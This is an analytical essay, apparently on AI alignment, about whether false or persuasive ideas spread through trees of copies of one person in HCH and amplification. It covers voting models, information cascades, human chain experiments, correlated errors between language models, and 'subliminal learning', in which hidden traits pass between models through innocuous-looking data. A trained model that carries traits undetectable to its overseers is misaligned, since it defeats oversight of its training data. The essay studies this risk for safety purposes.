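| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
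| Many | 60% | 95% |

Within five steps, almost nothing remains of what the first copy believed. Copies who sample return to the person's starting opinion, and copies who pick the likelier view greatly exaggerate it. Copies who pick the likelier view choose overruns every time they read an uninformative remark, so they give up the opposite view 52.5 per cent of the time. They give up the belief in overruns only when a remark contradicts its writer's view, which is 2.5 per cent of the time.

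In this example the long-run figure is 95 per cent for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent, so a person who leans only slightly towards an idea produces the same near-unanimity as one who is fairly sure of it. Better reporting could reduce this exaggeration. If copies wrote "I leaned towards overruns anyway, and this report tells me nothing new", the next reader could separate the evidence from the leaning.

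So in a tree of copies, a false idea doesn't have to be contagious to reach the root. It only has to be one the person already found plausible, because long chains gradually lose the evidence and keep the person's assumptions. The same drift removes false ideas that the person finds implausible, even if a confused copy at a leaf reports one confidently.

A tree only partly satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each learner hears from only one other learner, whereas a copy in a tree reads several answers and may have documents to consult. Modellers who gave each learner several teachers found that the outcome reflected the prior less directly. Evidence from the world can also weaken the prior's influence. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, cite earlier work by two of them in which learners talked about things that exist independently of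 them. Those chains ended closer to what a learner would believe after seeing the world. Copies who keep returning to the tram accounts should therefore drift less than copies who only read each other.

Longer messages also help, but how much depends on how copies choose between hypotheses. In simulations by Griffiths and Kalish, learners who sampled a hypothesis drifted more slowly when they received more data, but the end result was the same. For learners who picked the best hypothesis, more data made them less likely to end up with whatever the prior favoured. So a tree only a few levels deep might keep much of its evidence if copies sent each other full reports.

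The theorem also requires that a chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. It fails if there are two or more "sinks", meaning hypotheses that no later learner gives up once someone has adopted them. The chain then gets stuck in whichever sink it reaches first, so the starting data affect where it ends up. A message that no copy of the person ever drops would be a sink, so the theorem doesn't rule out the most persistent of Steiner's attractors.

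### Tests with people and mixed groups

Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned how the width of one bar on a screen related to the height of another, then gave heights for 50 widths without feedback. The computer used these answers as training examples for the next student, who didn't know where they came from. The first student in each chain learned a rising straight line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

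In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers settled into a rising line, usually within a few students. Three settled into a falling line and one never settled. Earlier research had found that people expect rising lines and learn them most easily, so most chains ended where the theory predicted. The students were different people who shared this expectation. Copies of one person would also share the personal expectations that vary between students and would normally counteract each other. But the students didn't have to assess an argument and couldn't go back to the original source, so the experiment supports the idea of drift without showing how strong it would be among careful readers.

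Navarro and colleagues found that a chain of people with different priors does not settle at the average of what they believe. Their simulated learners each heard ten sentences in an artificial language, judged how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half leaned weakly towards the rule and, in a chain of their own, would have followed it in 67 per cent of sentences. The other half leaned strongly against it and would have followed it in 9 per cent. The average of the two is 38 per cent, but the mixed chain settled at 27 per cent.

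In one simulation, learners with strong opinions hardly moved when they heard the others, while those with weak opinions moved a lot. In another, 95 per cent of the learners had no leaning and 5 per cent strongly favoured a rule, and the group ended up following it almost 80 per cent of the time. A mixed group may therefore not reach a moderate outcome. A tree of copies has no stubborn minority to pull the others along, but if the chosen person is stubborn about something, every copy in the tree will be too.

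Navarro and colleagues also simulated a jury in which everyone has heard the same trial. Twelve jurors vote one after another, and each can see the previous vote. Every juror privately thinks that the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of being in the right. They wrongly treat the previous juror's vote as fresh evidence that is correct 90 per cent of the time, so they count the same trial twice. In the long run, these jurors vote for the plaintiff 67 per cent of the time, and they usually vote as a block. The most common result is twelve votes for the plaintiff, and the next most common is twelve for the defendant.

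Copies could easily mistake a shared memory for independent evidence. A leaf who finds nothing about construction delays might fall back on a newspaper article that the person half remembers and report that trams usually open late. The copy who asked half remembers the same article, so the answer seems to confirm what that copy already suspected, although neither has learned anything new about trams.

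### How much do copies still differ?

Copies start to differ as soon as they begin work, because each has a different question. The copy who spends a day on maintenance accounts learns things that the copy with the construction question never sees. A misleading argument that depends on ignorance of those accounts will fail with the maintenance copy. This makes the copies somewhat independent in judging ideas that facts can refute. They are much less independent in judging an idea that appeals to the person's temperament, such as a distrust of planners, because a day of reading accounts probably won't change that temperament.

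The order in which copies see evidence also affects what they believe. A copy who reads the office's explanation of its revised forecast before hearing the rumour about it may dismiss the rumour, while a copy who hears the rumour first may read the explanation as an excuse. Chance can also lead copies to different beliefs if the simulation includes randomness.

A standard statistical formula gives a sense of how much such differences help. Suppose *n* copies estimate the cost of the tram line, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent people, and adding more copies can't raise this above 2. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent people, and the limit is 10. Nobody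 knows what ρ would be for copies of a person, and it would surely differ between questions.

### When the copies are a trained model

So far the copies have been exact, but the trained model that takes the person's place in IDA may have weaknesses that the person lacks. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would be just as trustworthy. He did not know how quickly this assurance fades as the imitation gets worse, and thought that it depends on how the imitation is inexact. He would worry little about a model that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent, whereas he thought a model that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human would give no assurance about anything that people can't detect. Christiano replied in the same text that he did not find perfect imitation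 plausible and that his approach did not depend on it.

Testers can find some of the copies' weaknesses by testing the person, but not those that come from inexact imitation. For example, the model might trust any claim laid out like an official report, even though the person doesn't. Every copy would share this flaw, along with any new one the model picks up in retraining.

Training can produce such flaws even without faulty examples. One possible cause is the reward for predictability, which worried Steiner. If gloomy messages make the person's answers more uniform, training may favour those messages even though nobody prefers them. Steiner thought preventing this might require expensive training on clean examples, many of them from actual humans.

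Existing language models share many errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. For pairs drawn from 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models.

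*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and that on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors among 15 models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

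These figures may overstate how similarly models reason. Some questions have one wrong option that is far more tempting than the rest, and people would fall for it too. If an answer key contains a mistake, models that agree on the right answer are also counted as making the same error. Better models fail on fewer questions, and the ones they still miss may be those with a tempting wrong option. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

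Still, copies of a single model should share at least as many errors as different models do. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that code written by one model varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, did not solve this. Randomness can therefore change the wording of an answer without making it an independent opinion.

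Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers without giving them the correct ones. The judges overrated every model less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. A copy who reviews a leaf's report has a similar problem, since they may accept errors they would have made themselves.

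### Traits that pass through training data

In a tree of people, an idea can spread only if someone reads a message that contains it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can also pass on traits through text that doesn't seem to contain them, and called this "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, but asked it only to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered with enthusiasm for cats.

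The traits passed mainly between models with the same base. One would expect the same in IDA, where each model learns from answers that an earlier version helped to write. A person who checked those answers for harmful ideas would find nothing to remove.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the questions. One student, trained by a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when given the standard introductory instruction from its training. Without that instruction it mentioned them in 13 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent for a model that had received no such training.

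These tests used small open models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. The results so far suggest that in IDA a hidden trait could pass from one model to the next, but might well vanish if the developers retrain the whole model or change the instructions around each question.

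## Does a tree of questions and answers dampen or amplify a spreading idea?

The tree can do either, depending on how each copy combines the answers they receive. A copy might repeat an idea as soon as one answer makes a good case for it, side with the majority, or pass on whichever answer seems most compelling. Simple models of these three habits give very different results, but the models are only illustrations. Their numbers don't come from experiments, and they assume that each copy always follows the same habit, which no real person would do.

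### When one persuasive answer is enough

Suppose that each copy asks *b* questions. With probability μ, a copy comes up with the idea afresh, without having read it in any answer. With probability τ, the pass-on probability, a copy who reads the idea in one answer repeats it in their own. Let *p* be the chance that an answer at some level of the tree carries the idea. The chance one level up is then

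*p*′ = 1 − (1 − μ)(1 − τ*p*)^*b*

The right-hand side is 1 minus the chance that the copy's answer stays free of the idea. The answer stays free of it if the copy doesn't invent the idea, which has probability 1 − μ, and none of the *b* answers it reads passes the idea on. Each of those answers passes it on with probability τ*p*, because the answer must contain the idea (probability *p*) and the copy must then repeat it (probability τ). Leaves consult nobody, so *p* starts at μ. The model assumes that μ and τ are the same everywhere and that each answer has an independent chance to persuade.

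An idea from one leaf must survive *d* retellings to reach the root, which happens with probability τ^*d*. With τ = 0.4 and ten levels, that is about 1 in 9,500. But a tree with *b* = 5 and ten levels has almost ten million leaves. If every leaf had such an idea, about a thousand of them would reach the root, since *b*^*d* × τ^*d* = (*b*τ)^*d* = 2^10. Extra levels therefore add less and less to the risk if *b*τ is below 1, but each one multiplies the risk if *b*τ is above 1.

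The table shows the share of answers that carry the idea when *b* = 5 and one copy in 10,000 invents it (μ = 0.0001). The threshold *b*τ = 1 is at τ = 0.2.

| Levels above the leaves | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 18% |
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 85% |
| Many | 0.02% | 1.6% | 89% |

The same threshold appears in the theory of branching processes, which describes how a family line grows or dies out when each member has a random number of children. According to lecture notes from the University of Auckland, the line has a chance of lasting forever only if the average member has more than one child. Counting down from the root of the tree, the equivalent of a child is an open channel, meaning an answer whose reader would repeat the idea if the answer contained it. Each copy has *b*τ open channels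 on average. With *b* = 5 and τ = 0.4, there is an 89 per cent chance that a network of open channels runs from the root to the bottom of a very deep tree. A network that large will almost certainly include a copy who invents the idea.

So the final 89 per cent hardly depends on how often copies invent the idea. When *b*τ = 2, halving that rate delays the spread by only one level. The dangerous ideas can also be rare. Suppose 99 in 100 stray ideas have a pass-on probability of 0.05 and the remaining one has 0.4. The average probability is far below the threshold, but the rare kind still spreads, about seven levels later than if every stray idea were of that kind.

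The chances may not be separate, because a copy who has rejected an argument once will probably reject it again when another answer contains it. If each copy is either open or closed to the idea, however often they read it, the threshold is still *b*τ = 1, because a rare idea seldom appears in two answers at once. But the share in a deep tree then levels off at about 36 per cent instead of 89.

Small trees are fairly safe either way. In the tree of thirteen copies, even an idea that every copy repeats (τ = 1) reaches the root only if one of them invents it, which happens about 0.13 per cent of the time when μ = 0.0001. Christiano worried about larger systems in which one bad contribution ruins the whole. If a result depends on ten decisions and each goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the result is bad almost 10 per cent of the time. He warned that after several rounds of such combining, the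 probability of failure could quickly approach 1, even if it started out extremely small.

### When copies take a vote

Suppose instead that a copy puts the same question to three others and adopts the answer that at least two of them give. Let *p* now be the chance that an answer is wrong. Assume that the question has two possible answers and that the three copies err independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. Together that makes

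*p*′ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote among three people cuts an error rate of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If each voter first puts the question to three others and adopts the majority answer, and so on down the tree, the rate falls to 0.23 per cent after two rounds and 0.0016 per cent after three. But voting reduces errors only if the error rate starts below one half. An argument that misleads the person 60 per cent of the time misleads 65 per cent of majorities after one round, 72 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three.

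The formula also assumes that nobody makes a mistake in counting the votes or reporting the result. *Probabilistic Logics*, a set of lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952, drops this assumption. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine made of unreliable parts could work reliably. In his model, the part that takes the vote reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, so that

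*p*′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If ε is below 1/6 and the error rate starts below one half, repeated voting brings the error rate down to a steady level of roughly ε + 3ε². With ε = 0.08, the steady level is a little over 0.1. If ε is 1/6 or more, each vote moves the error rate closer to one half, until the output is no better than a coin toss. The error rate cannot fall below ε, because the last part can fail too. Likewise, the root of a tree can always misread the answers it receives, even if they are all correct.

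To compute anything, a machine must also combine different inputs between votes, and each such step can add together the errors of all its inputs. Von Neumann's construction needed ε below 0.73 per cent to keep errors under control throughout a computation. The number of parts also roughly tripled with each additional step in the longest chain, which is why he called the construction impractical. Asking every question three times in a ten-level tree would multiply the number of leaves by 3^10, or 59,049.

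Christiano hoped to alternate the two kinds of step in a similar way. Combining answers multiplies a small error rate by some constant, while voting can reduce it to roughly its square, so the two steps together lower the error rate if it starts low enough. Suppose that a copy combines five answers, any one of which can ruin the result, and that the reader then takes the majority of three such results. If each answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the combined results are wrong 4.9 per cent of the time and the majority 0.7 per cent. If each answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of about 1.5 per cent, the majority is wrong 2.6 per cent of the time, and the error rate grows with every round.

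Voting is harder on open questions, where three sensible copies may give three different answers. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one of them, a vote cannot rule out the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1 per cent. He proposed that three copies talk for a while, each propose an action, and then all vote for every proposal they approve of. Talking helps them agree, but if one copy has picked up a persuasive false idea, the other two hear it before they vote.

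Copies also share weaknesses, so their errors are not fully independent even if they never talk to each other. The same applies to an example from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, in which three instances of one language model take a majority vote on a patient's symptoms. To add shared errors to the formula, suppose that every copy gives the same wrong answer on a share *c* of questions, and that on the rest the copies err independently with probability *q*. The overall error rate is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. Voting reduces *q* but not *c*. The table compares two trees in which each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time before any vote.

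| Rounds of voting | All errors independent (*c* = 0) | Every copy errs on 2% of questions (*c* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0016% | 2.0% |

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. With independent errors, about 0.14 per cent of unanimous verdicts in the first vote are wrong. With the 2 per cent of shared errors, the figure is 2.6 per cent, almost twenty times higher, and a copy who sees three identical answers cannot tell whether the tree has shared errors. Any false idea that reliably persuades this particular person belongs to *c*. Voting can therefore remove most slips and individual copies' passing enthusiasms while keeping the false ideas that appeal to every copy.

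### When the most compelling answer wins

A copy may have room for only one of the remarks that came in and choose the one that seems most compelling. This is the habit behind Wentworth's argument that a tree selects for messages that are good at getting passed on. To model it, split the appeal of a message into two parts:

appeal = merit + persuasive surplus

Merit is the part that the evidence justifies. The surplus is everything else that makes a message hard to leave out, such as an alarming tone or a good story. The surplus can be negative, as when a careful qualification makes a true warning sound dull.

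In the first case, merit and surplus vary independently, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A message picked at random then has an average surplus of 0. The most appealing of five messages has an average surplus of 0.8, the most appealing of 100 has 1.8, and the most appealing of 10,000 has 2.7, so the surplus grows more and more slowly as candidates are added. The winner's average merit grows by the same amount, because merit and surplus contribute equally to appeal. The root would get messages that are slicker than average but also better founded, so this selection is not obviously harmful.

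The result changes if the surplus is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one message in 100 has a surplus above 10, one in 10,000 has a surplus above 100, and so on in the same proportion, while merit still follows the bell curve. The most appealing of 100 messages then has an average surplus of about 18 and an average merit of only 0.3. With 10,000 messages, the averages are about 177 and 0.03, so the top message has hardly more merit than a random pick. It gets to the top through an extreme surplus and its merit hardly matters, whereas under the bell curve the top message is usually fairly good in both respects. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for messages between copies.

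The effective number of candidates also matters. If every copy passed on the most compelling answer word for word, the root would receive the most compelling of all *b*^*d* leaf answers, because that answer would be chosen at every level on its way up. With *b* = 5 and ten levels, there would be almost ten million candidates.

A real tree has far fewer candidates, because only stray remarks compete. If one leaf in 10,000 adds such a remark, about a thousand candidates remain. Under the bell curve, this reduces the winner's surplus only from 3.8 to 2.3, but under the heavy tail it divides the surplus by a hundred. Many of the thousand remarks will also be duplicates, because the leaves are the same person and tend to think alike. And an argument that the copy with the construction question finds compelling may mean little to the root.

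Retelling weakens selection further. Suppose each retelling preserves half of a message's surplus and fresh variation replaces the rest. Under the bell curve, with five candidates in each contest, the winner's surplus levels off at about 1.6, no matter how deep the tree is. Copies who quote each other exactly lose this protection.

The copies all share one person's weaknesses, which makes selection among messages stronger than it would be among strangers. A message that appeals to those weaknesses has the same advantage at every level of the tree.

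### How an idea gets from one branch to another

In all three models, ideas only travel upwards, but they can also travel down and across if a copy reads one answer before writing the next question. Suppose the root's first question is about cost, and the answer mentions signs that the transport office forged its figures. A root who half believes this might ask the next copy, "What else could go wrong, given that we can't trust the office's figures?" instead of "What could go wrong with each design?" That copy has no reason to doubt the premise and may well answer that distorted ridership forecasts are the main risk. The root now seems to have heard about the forgery from two branches.

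How far this mistake misleads the root depends on how strong it thinks each answer is as evidence. Suppose the root starts with even odds that the figures are forged, and an answer is four times as likely to mention forgery if they are forged as if they are not. Three independent answers that mention forgery multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent. But if two of the answers mention forgery only because the question did, they would have mentioned it whether or not it was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The odds should therefore be 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and the root reaches 64 to 1 only by counting one piece of evidence three times.

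An echo can also be partial. Suppose a copy who gets the loaded question would mention forgery 90 per cent of the time when it happened and 80 per cent of the time when it did not. An answer that mentions forgery then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. With one real answer and two of these, the odds are about 5 to 1. An answer that fails to mention forgery despite the loaded question is more informative, because it halves the odds. But it is easy to overlook, because it covers only delays and old mine workings, with no note that anything is missing.

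The error grows quickly as answers move up. The cost copy might already have made this mistake with three leaves and reported the forgery to the root at odds of 64 to 1. If the other two branches then echo the claim at the same odds, the root gets apparent odds of 64 × 64 × 64, or about 262,000 to 1, from a single leaf's remark that was worth 4 to 1.

Follow-up questions can also push an idea over the threshold. Suppose a tree has *b* = 5 and a copy who reads the idea repeats it 10 per cent of the time, so that *b*τ = 0.5 and the idea stays rare. If copies can ask follow-up questions, another 30 per cent are intrigued enough to ask about the idea, and half of those get a reply that echoes it and convinces them. The pass-on probability rises to 0.25 and *b*τ to 1.25, so the idea can spread through a deep tree. But if copies ask neutrally and the replies expose the idea as a mistake, τ falls,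 because some copies who would have repeated the idea drop it.

Asking all the questions at once stops these echoes between siblings, but it doesn't make the answers independent. If the city's original question to the root assumes that the office forged its figures, the root may pass this assumption to every branch. Three leaves may also rely on the same newspaper article, and the parent can find this out only if the leaves name their source.

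### Cascades need an audience

Economists have studied a related way that groups can go wrong, even when everyone reasons sensibly and nobody is especially persuasive. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, consider people who decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private clue that is correct with some probability above one half, and can see all the earlier choices but not the earlier clues.

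The first person follows their own clue. The second can work out that clue, and follows their own if the two agree. If the clues disagree, they cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third has more reason to adopt than to reject, even if their own clue is against it. The third person therefore adopts whatever their clue is, so nobody can infer the clue from their choice. That leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third, and likewise everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

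Cascades start quickly. Even if the clues are barely better than guesses, the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1 per cent. Cascades are also often wrong. If clues are correct two thirds of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula implies that 29 per cent of cascades settle on the wrong choice, however long the queue is. That is only slightly better than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong 33 per cent of the time.

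Anderson and Holt (1997) tested this with paid participants in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. In each round, participants saw private draws from one of two urns and took turns publicly guessing which urn it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the first guesses matched, but participants followed the crowd less reliably than the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that when participants in Anderson and Holt's experiment had a draw that contradicted a cascade, they went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time.

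Anderson and Holt's queues had only six people. Goeree and colleagues used queues of 20 and 40, with clues that were correct either five or six times out of nine. A cascade formed in all 322 sequences, but somebody broke it in 297 of them. In 84 per cent of these breaks, the person's own clue went against the cascade, so later participants could learn something useful from a break. After a cascade collapsed, another could form on the other side, and right cascades replaced wrong ones more often than the reverse. The participants helped those behind them by trusting their own clues more than a perfectly rational person would.

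Siblings who answer in isolation cannot start a cascade, because none of them sees what the others chose. If clues are right two thirds of the time, the majority of five isolated siblings is right 79 per cent of the time, while an endless queue ends up right only 71 per cent of the time. But a parent who writes, "Two of you have already told me to choose the buses. Do you agree?" puts the siblings in a queue, where two matching answers can be enough to make the rest ignore their own clues. In the laboratory, some participants stuck to their own clues and others did not, whereas the copies in a tree are all equally ready to contradict a majority. Copies of a timid person might therefore break far fewer cascades than these participants did.

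Queues do much better if people can see each other's clues as well as their choices. Someone who follows a wrong choice then still adds their clue to what everyone knows, and enough opposing clues eventually change people's minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that people can abandon a wrong choice in this version but never do in the basic one. In a tree, a parent can get the same effect by passing on each sibling's evidence without the sibling's conclusion. But siblings who read each other's evidence also read any persuasive remarks that come with it.

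### Width, depth and the order of questions

When one persuasive answer is enough to make a copy repeat an idea, a wider tree has a lower threshold for spread. If each copy asks three questions, an idea needs a pass-on probability above 1/3 to spread, but if each asks ten, it needs only a probability above 1/10. In practice, the pass-on probability τ may fall as the number of questions *b* rises, because a copy who reads ten answers has less room to repeat something from each. If an answer has room for only one stray remark and every incoming answer contains one, equally appealing remarks each have a pass-on probability of 1/*b*. Then *b*τ is exactly 1, the threshold, at any width, and a remark more appealing than the others exceeds it. Width reduces errors only if copies put the same question to several others, and even then it doesn't reduce the errors they share.

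A deep tree can be safer than a shallow one. Suppose two trees each have 1,024 leaves, but the deep one has ten levels and two questions per copy, while the shallow one has two levels and 32 questions per copy. If τ = 0.4 and one copy in 10,000 invents a false idea, the idea reaches the root about 1.8 per cent of the time in the shallow tree, but only 0.05 per cent of the time in the deep one. The deep tree is below the threshold, and a copy at each of its ten levels can drop the idea.

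Copies can also drop true ideas. If each copy passes on an important discovery 90 per cent of the time, it gets from a leaf to the root 81 per cent of the time in the wide tree and 35 per cent of the time in the deep one. The deep tree filters out falsehoods much better, but it also loses more discoveries. In long chains, messages also drift towards what the person already believed, as in Griffiths and Kalish's model.

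A copy must also choose whether to ask its questions all at once or one at a time. Asking them all at once isolates the siblings that answer, so no echoes or cascades can form between them. Asking one at a time lets the copy check a surprising claim before repeating it, but a badly worded check will seem to confirm the claim.

When developers train an approximation of HCH, the difficulty of training may determine the tree's shape. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that making the tree much deeper takes more rounds of training, while making it wider is easier because all copies are the same model. That gives developers a reason to prefer wide trees, where a less persuasive idea can cross the threshold for spreading.

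## How far does experience with human groups carry over?

The models of spread depend on numbers that nobody has measured for copies, most importantly how often a reader repeats what they have read. Rough figures exist for people. Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on a game of "emotional telephone", and psychologists have run versions of it for decades. One person reads a text and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in *Remembering* (1932), in which British participants retold a Native American story and gradually changed it to fit their own culture.

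### Alarm in a chain of people

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, followed information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, down 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views on triclosan and then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 came up in the next conversation and 3 in the last, all of them distorted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breast-feeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

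The alarm lasted longer than the facts. According to curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, the tenth speaker made 24 per cent as many negative statements as the first, but only 11 per cent as many positive ones. Speakers who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and less worried speakers tended to drop the alarming ones, although this correlation was weak. Listeners then moved towards what they heard, roughly according to the formula

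*α*′ = *α* + *s*(*σ* − *α*)

Here *α* is the listener's view of the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is the share of negative statements among the positive and negative ones in the message. The influence factor *s* was about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.6 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative therefore moves to 0.69.

Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains, in which each speaker also added or removed statements at random, with a bias towards their own view. Simulated people with varied opinions reproduced the gradual rise in alarm. When everyone started with the same opinion, as copies would, the effect was stronger. After 50 retellings, most messages were either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, even if the first message had been balanced. If the group had no leaning, small random changes early in the chain could push the message either way, so a tree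 of copies of an open-minded person might end up alarmed on one occasion and complacent on another.

The simulation assumes the biased retelling that produces this result, so it can't show how biased careful copies would be. The experiment also measured changes in tone and opinion, which aren't necessarily errors. The real risk of triclosan was unclear, so the people at the end of a chain may have been right to worry.

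A copy who suspects a report has become distorted could go back to the original documents. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested this remedy with 154 people in 14 chains, half of them writing about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles, which together contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and wrote a message to the next person. Each chain split in two at the sixth position. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other branch also read the original articles.

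Seeing the articles made the sixth person's message more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20 per cent instead of 61. It did not clearly make the message less negative. In the chains about nuclear energy, the sixth messages in both branches were more negative than the first, and the difference between the branches was not statistically significant. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it suggests that a copy with access to the tram accounts might correct every figure in a report but keep its gloomy tone.

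People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages and changed their own opinions less. In a tree, every copy starts with the same person's knowledge, so the choice of person matters. If that person knew little about transport finance, every copy would lack this protection.

*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) came closest to Steiner's question, because it also changed the participants' mood. In 92 chains of four people, participants retold a story that contained good, bad and ambiguous events. They retained the bad events more often than the good ones, and retold the ambiguous events as increasingly bad. Participants made anxious by videos did not pass on more bad news than those who had been calmed. So a message can grow gloomier even if its readers aren't gloomy, and choosing a person with a steady temperament may not prevent this.

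In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online journal club about the experiment, Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if the participants had believed the story was true. He argued that fiction needs trouble to be interesting, while a true account can be dull. Copies who report to each other are trying to tell the truth, so this is a fair objection to using the experiment here. It applies less to the chains about triclosan and nuclear energy, where people were discussing real risks and the messages still became more negative.

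Alarming messages do not always spread best. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes games in which a disaster might strike and players could send their neighbours warnings or reassurances. The reassurances spread faster than the warnings, even when the reassurances were false. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) found another exception in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*. Which messages spread best seems to depend on the situation, and in a tree they might include "the transport office has everything under control" as well as "the transport office always lies".

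### Retelling and choosing what to share

Most chain experiments require people to retell whatever they receive, so they are better evidence about how retelling changes a message (convergence) than about which messages people choose to repeat (selection). *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) studied both with the same texts. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in chains of three retold a short news item. Half of the chains got a version in which one detail was more negative, threatening or disgusting. In the second, another 1,200 people only said whether they would share the items online.

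Negative versions had an advantage in both the retelling and sharing experiments, threatening versions had one only in retelling, and disgusting details had none in either. Negative versions could therefore benefit from both convergence and selection, whereas the advantage of threatening ones may depend on people having to remember and rephrase them. Copies who can reread and quote a report would lose less of it through forgetting than the people in these chains.

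The same experiments give a rough first estimate of the pass-on probability τ. In the conversations about triclosan, a piece of information that had survived the first two steps had about an 80 per cent chance of surviving each further one. In Jagiello and Hills's written messages, the chance was about 64 per cent. In the model where one persuasive answer is enough, an idea could spread through a deep tree at either rate if each copy asked at least two questions. But these participants only had to pass on what they had heard, while a copy has a question to answer and can leave out anything the answer doesn't need.

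Acerbi's second experiment shows how much this freedom matters. When people could choose, they said they would share an item with friends 18 per cent of the time and anonymously 27 per cent of the time. An idea would need six questions per copy to spread at the first rate and four at the second. These figures measure what people said they would do with ordinary news items that nobody had designed to be irresistible, but they suggest that realistic trees could lie on either side of the threshold.

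Seeing what others have chosen can also make popular things more popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In these worlds the hits were bigger and harder to predict. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone seldom did badly, and the least liked seldom became hits, but the rest could do well or badly. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing alone came first in one world and 40th in another.

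A basic tree has no such charts, because each copy sees only the answers to their own questions. The shared memory in Zhu's version of strong HCH could introduce them, for example if copies could see how many others had consulted an entry. An early entry of average quality might then become the one everybody reads.

### Ought's trees of people

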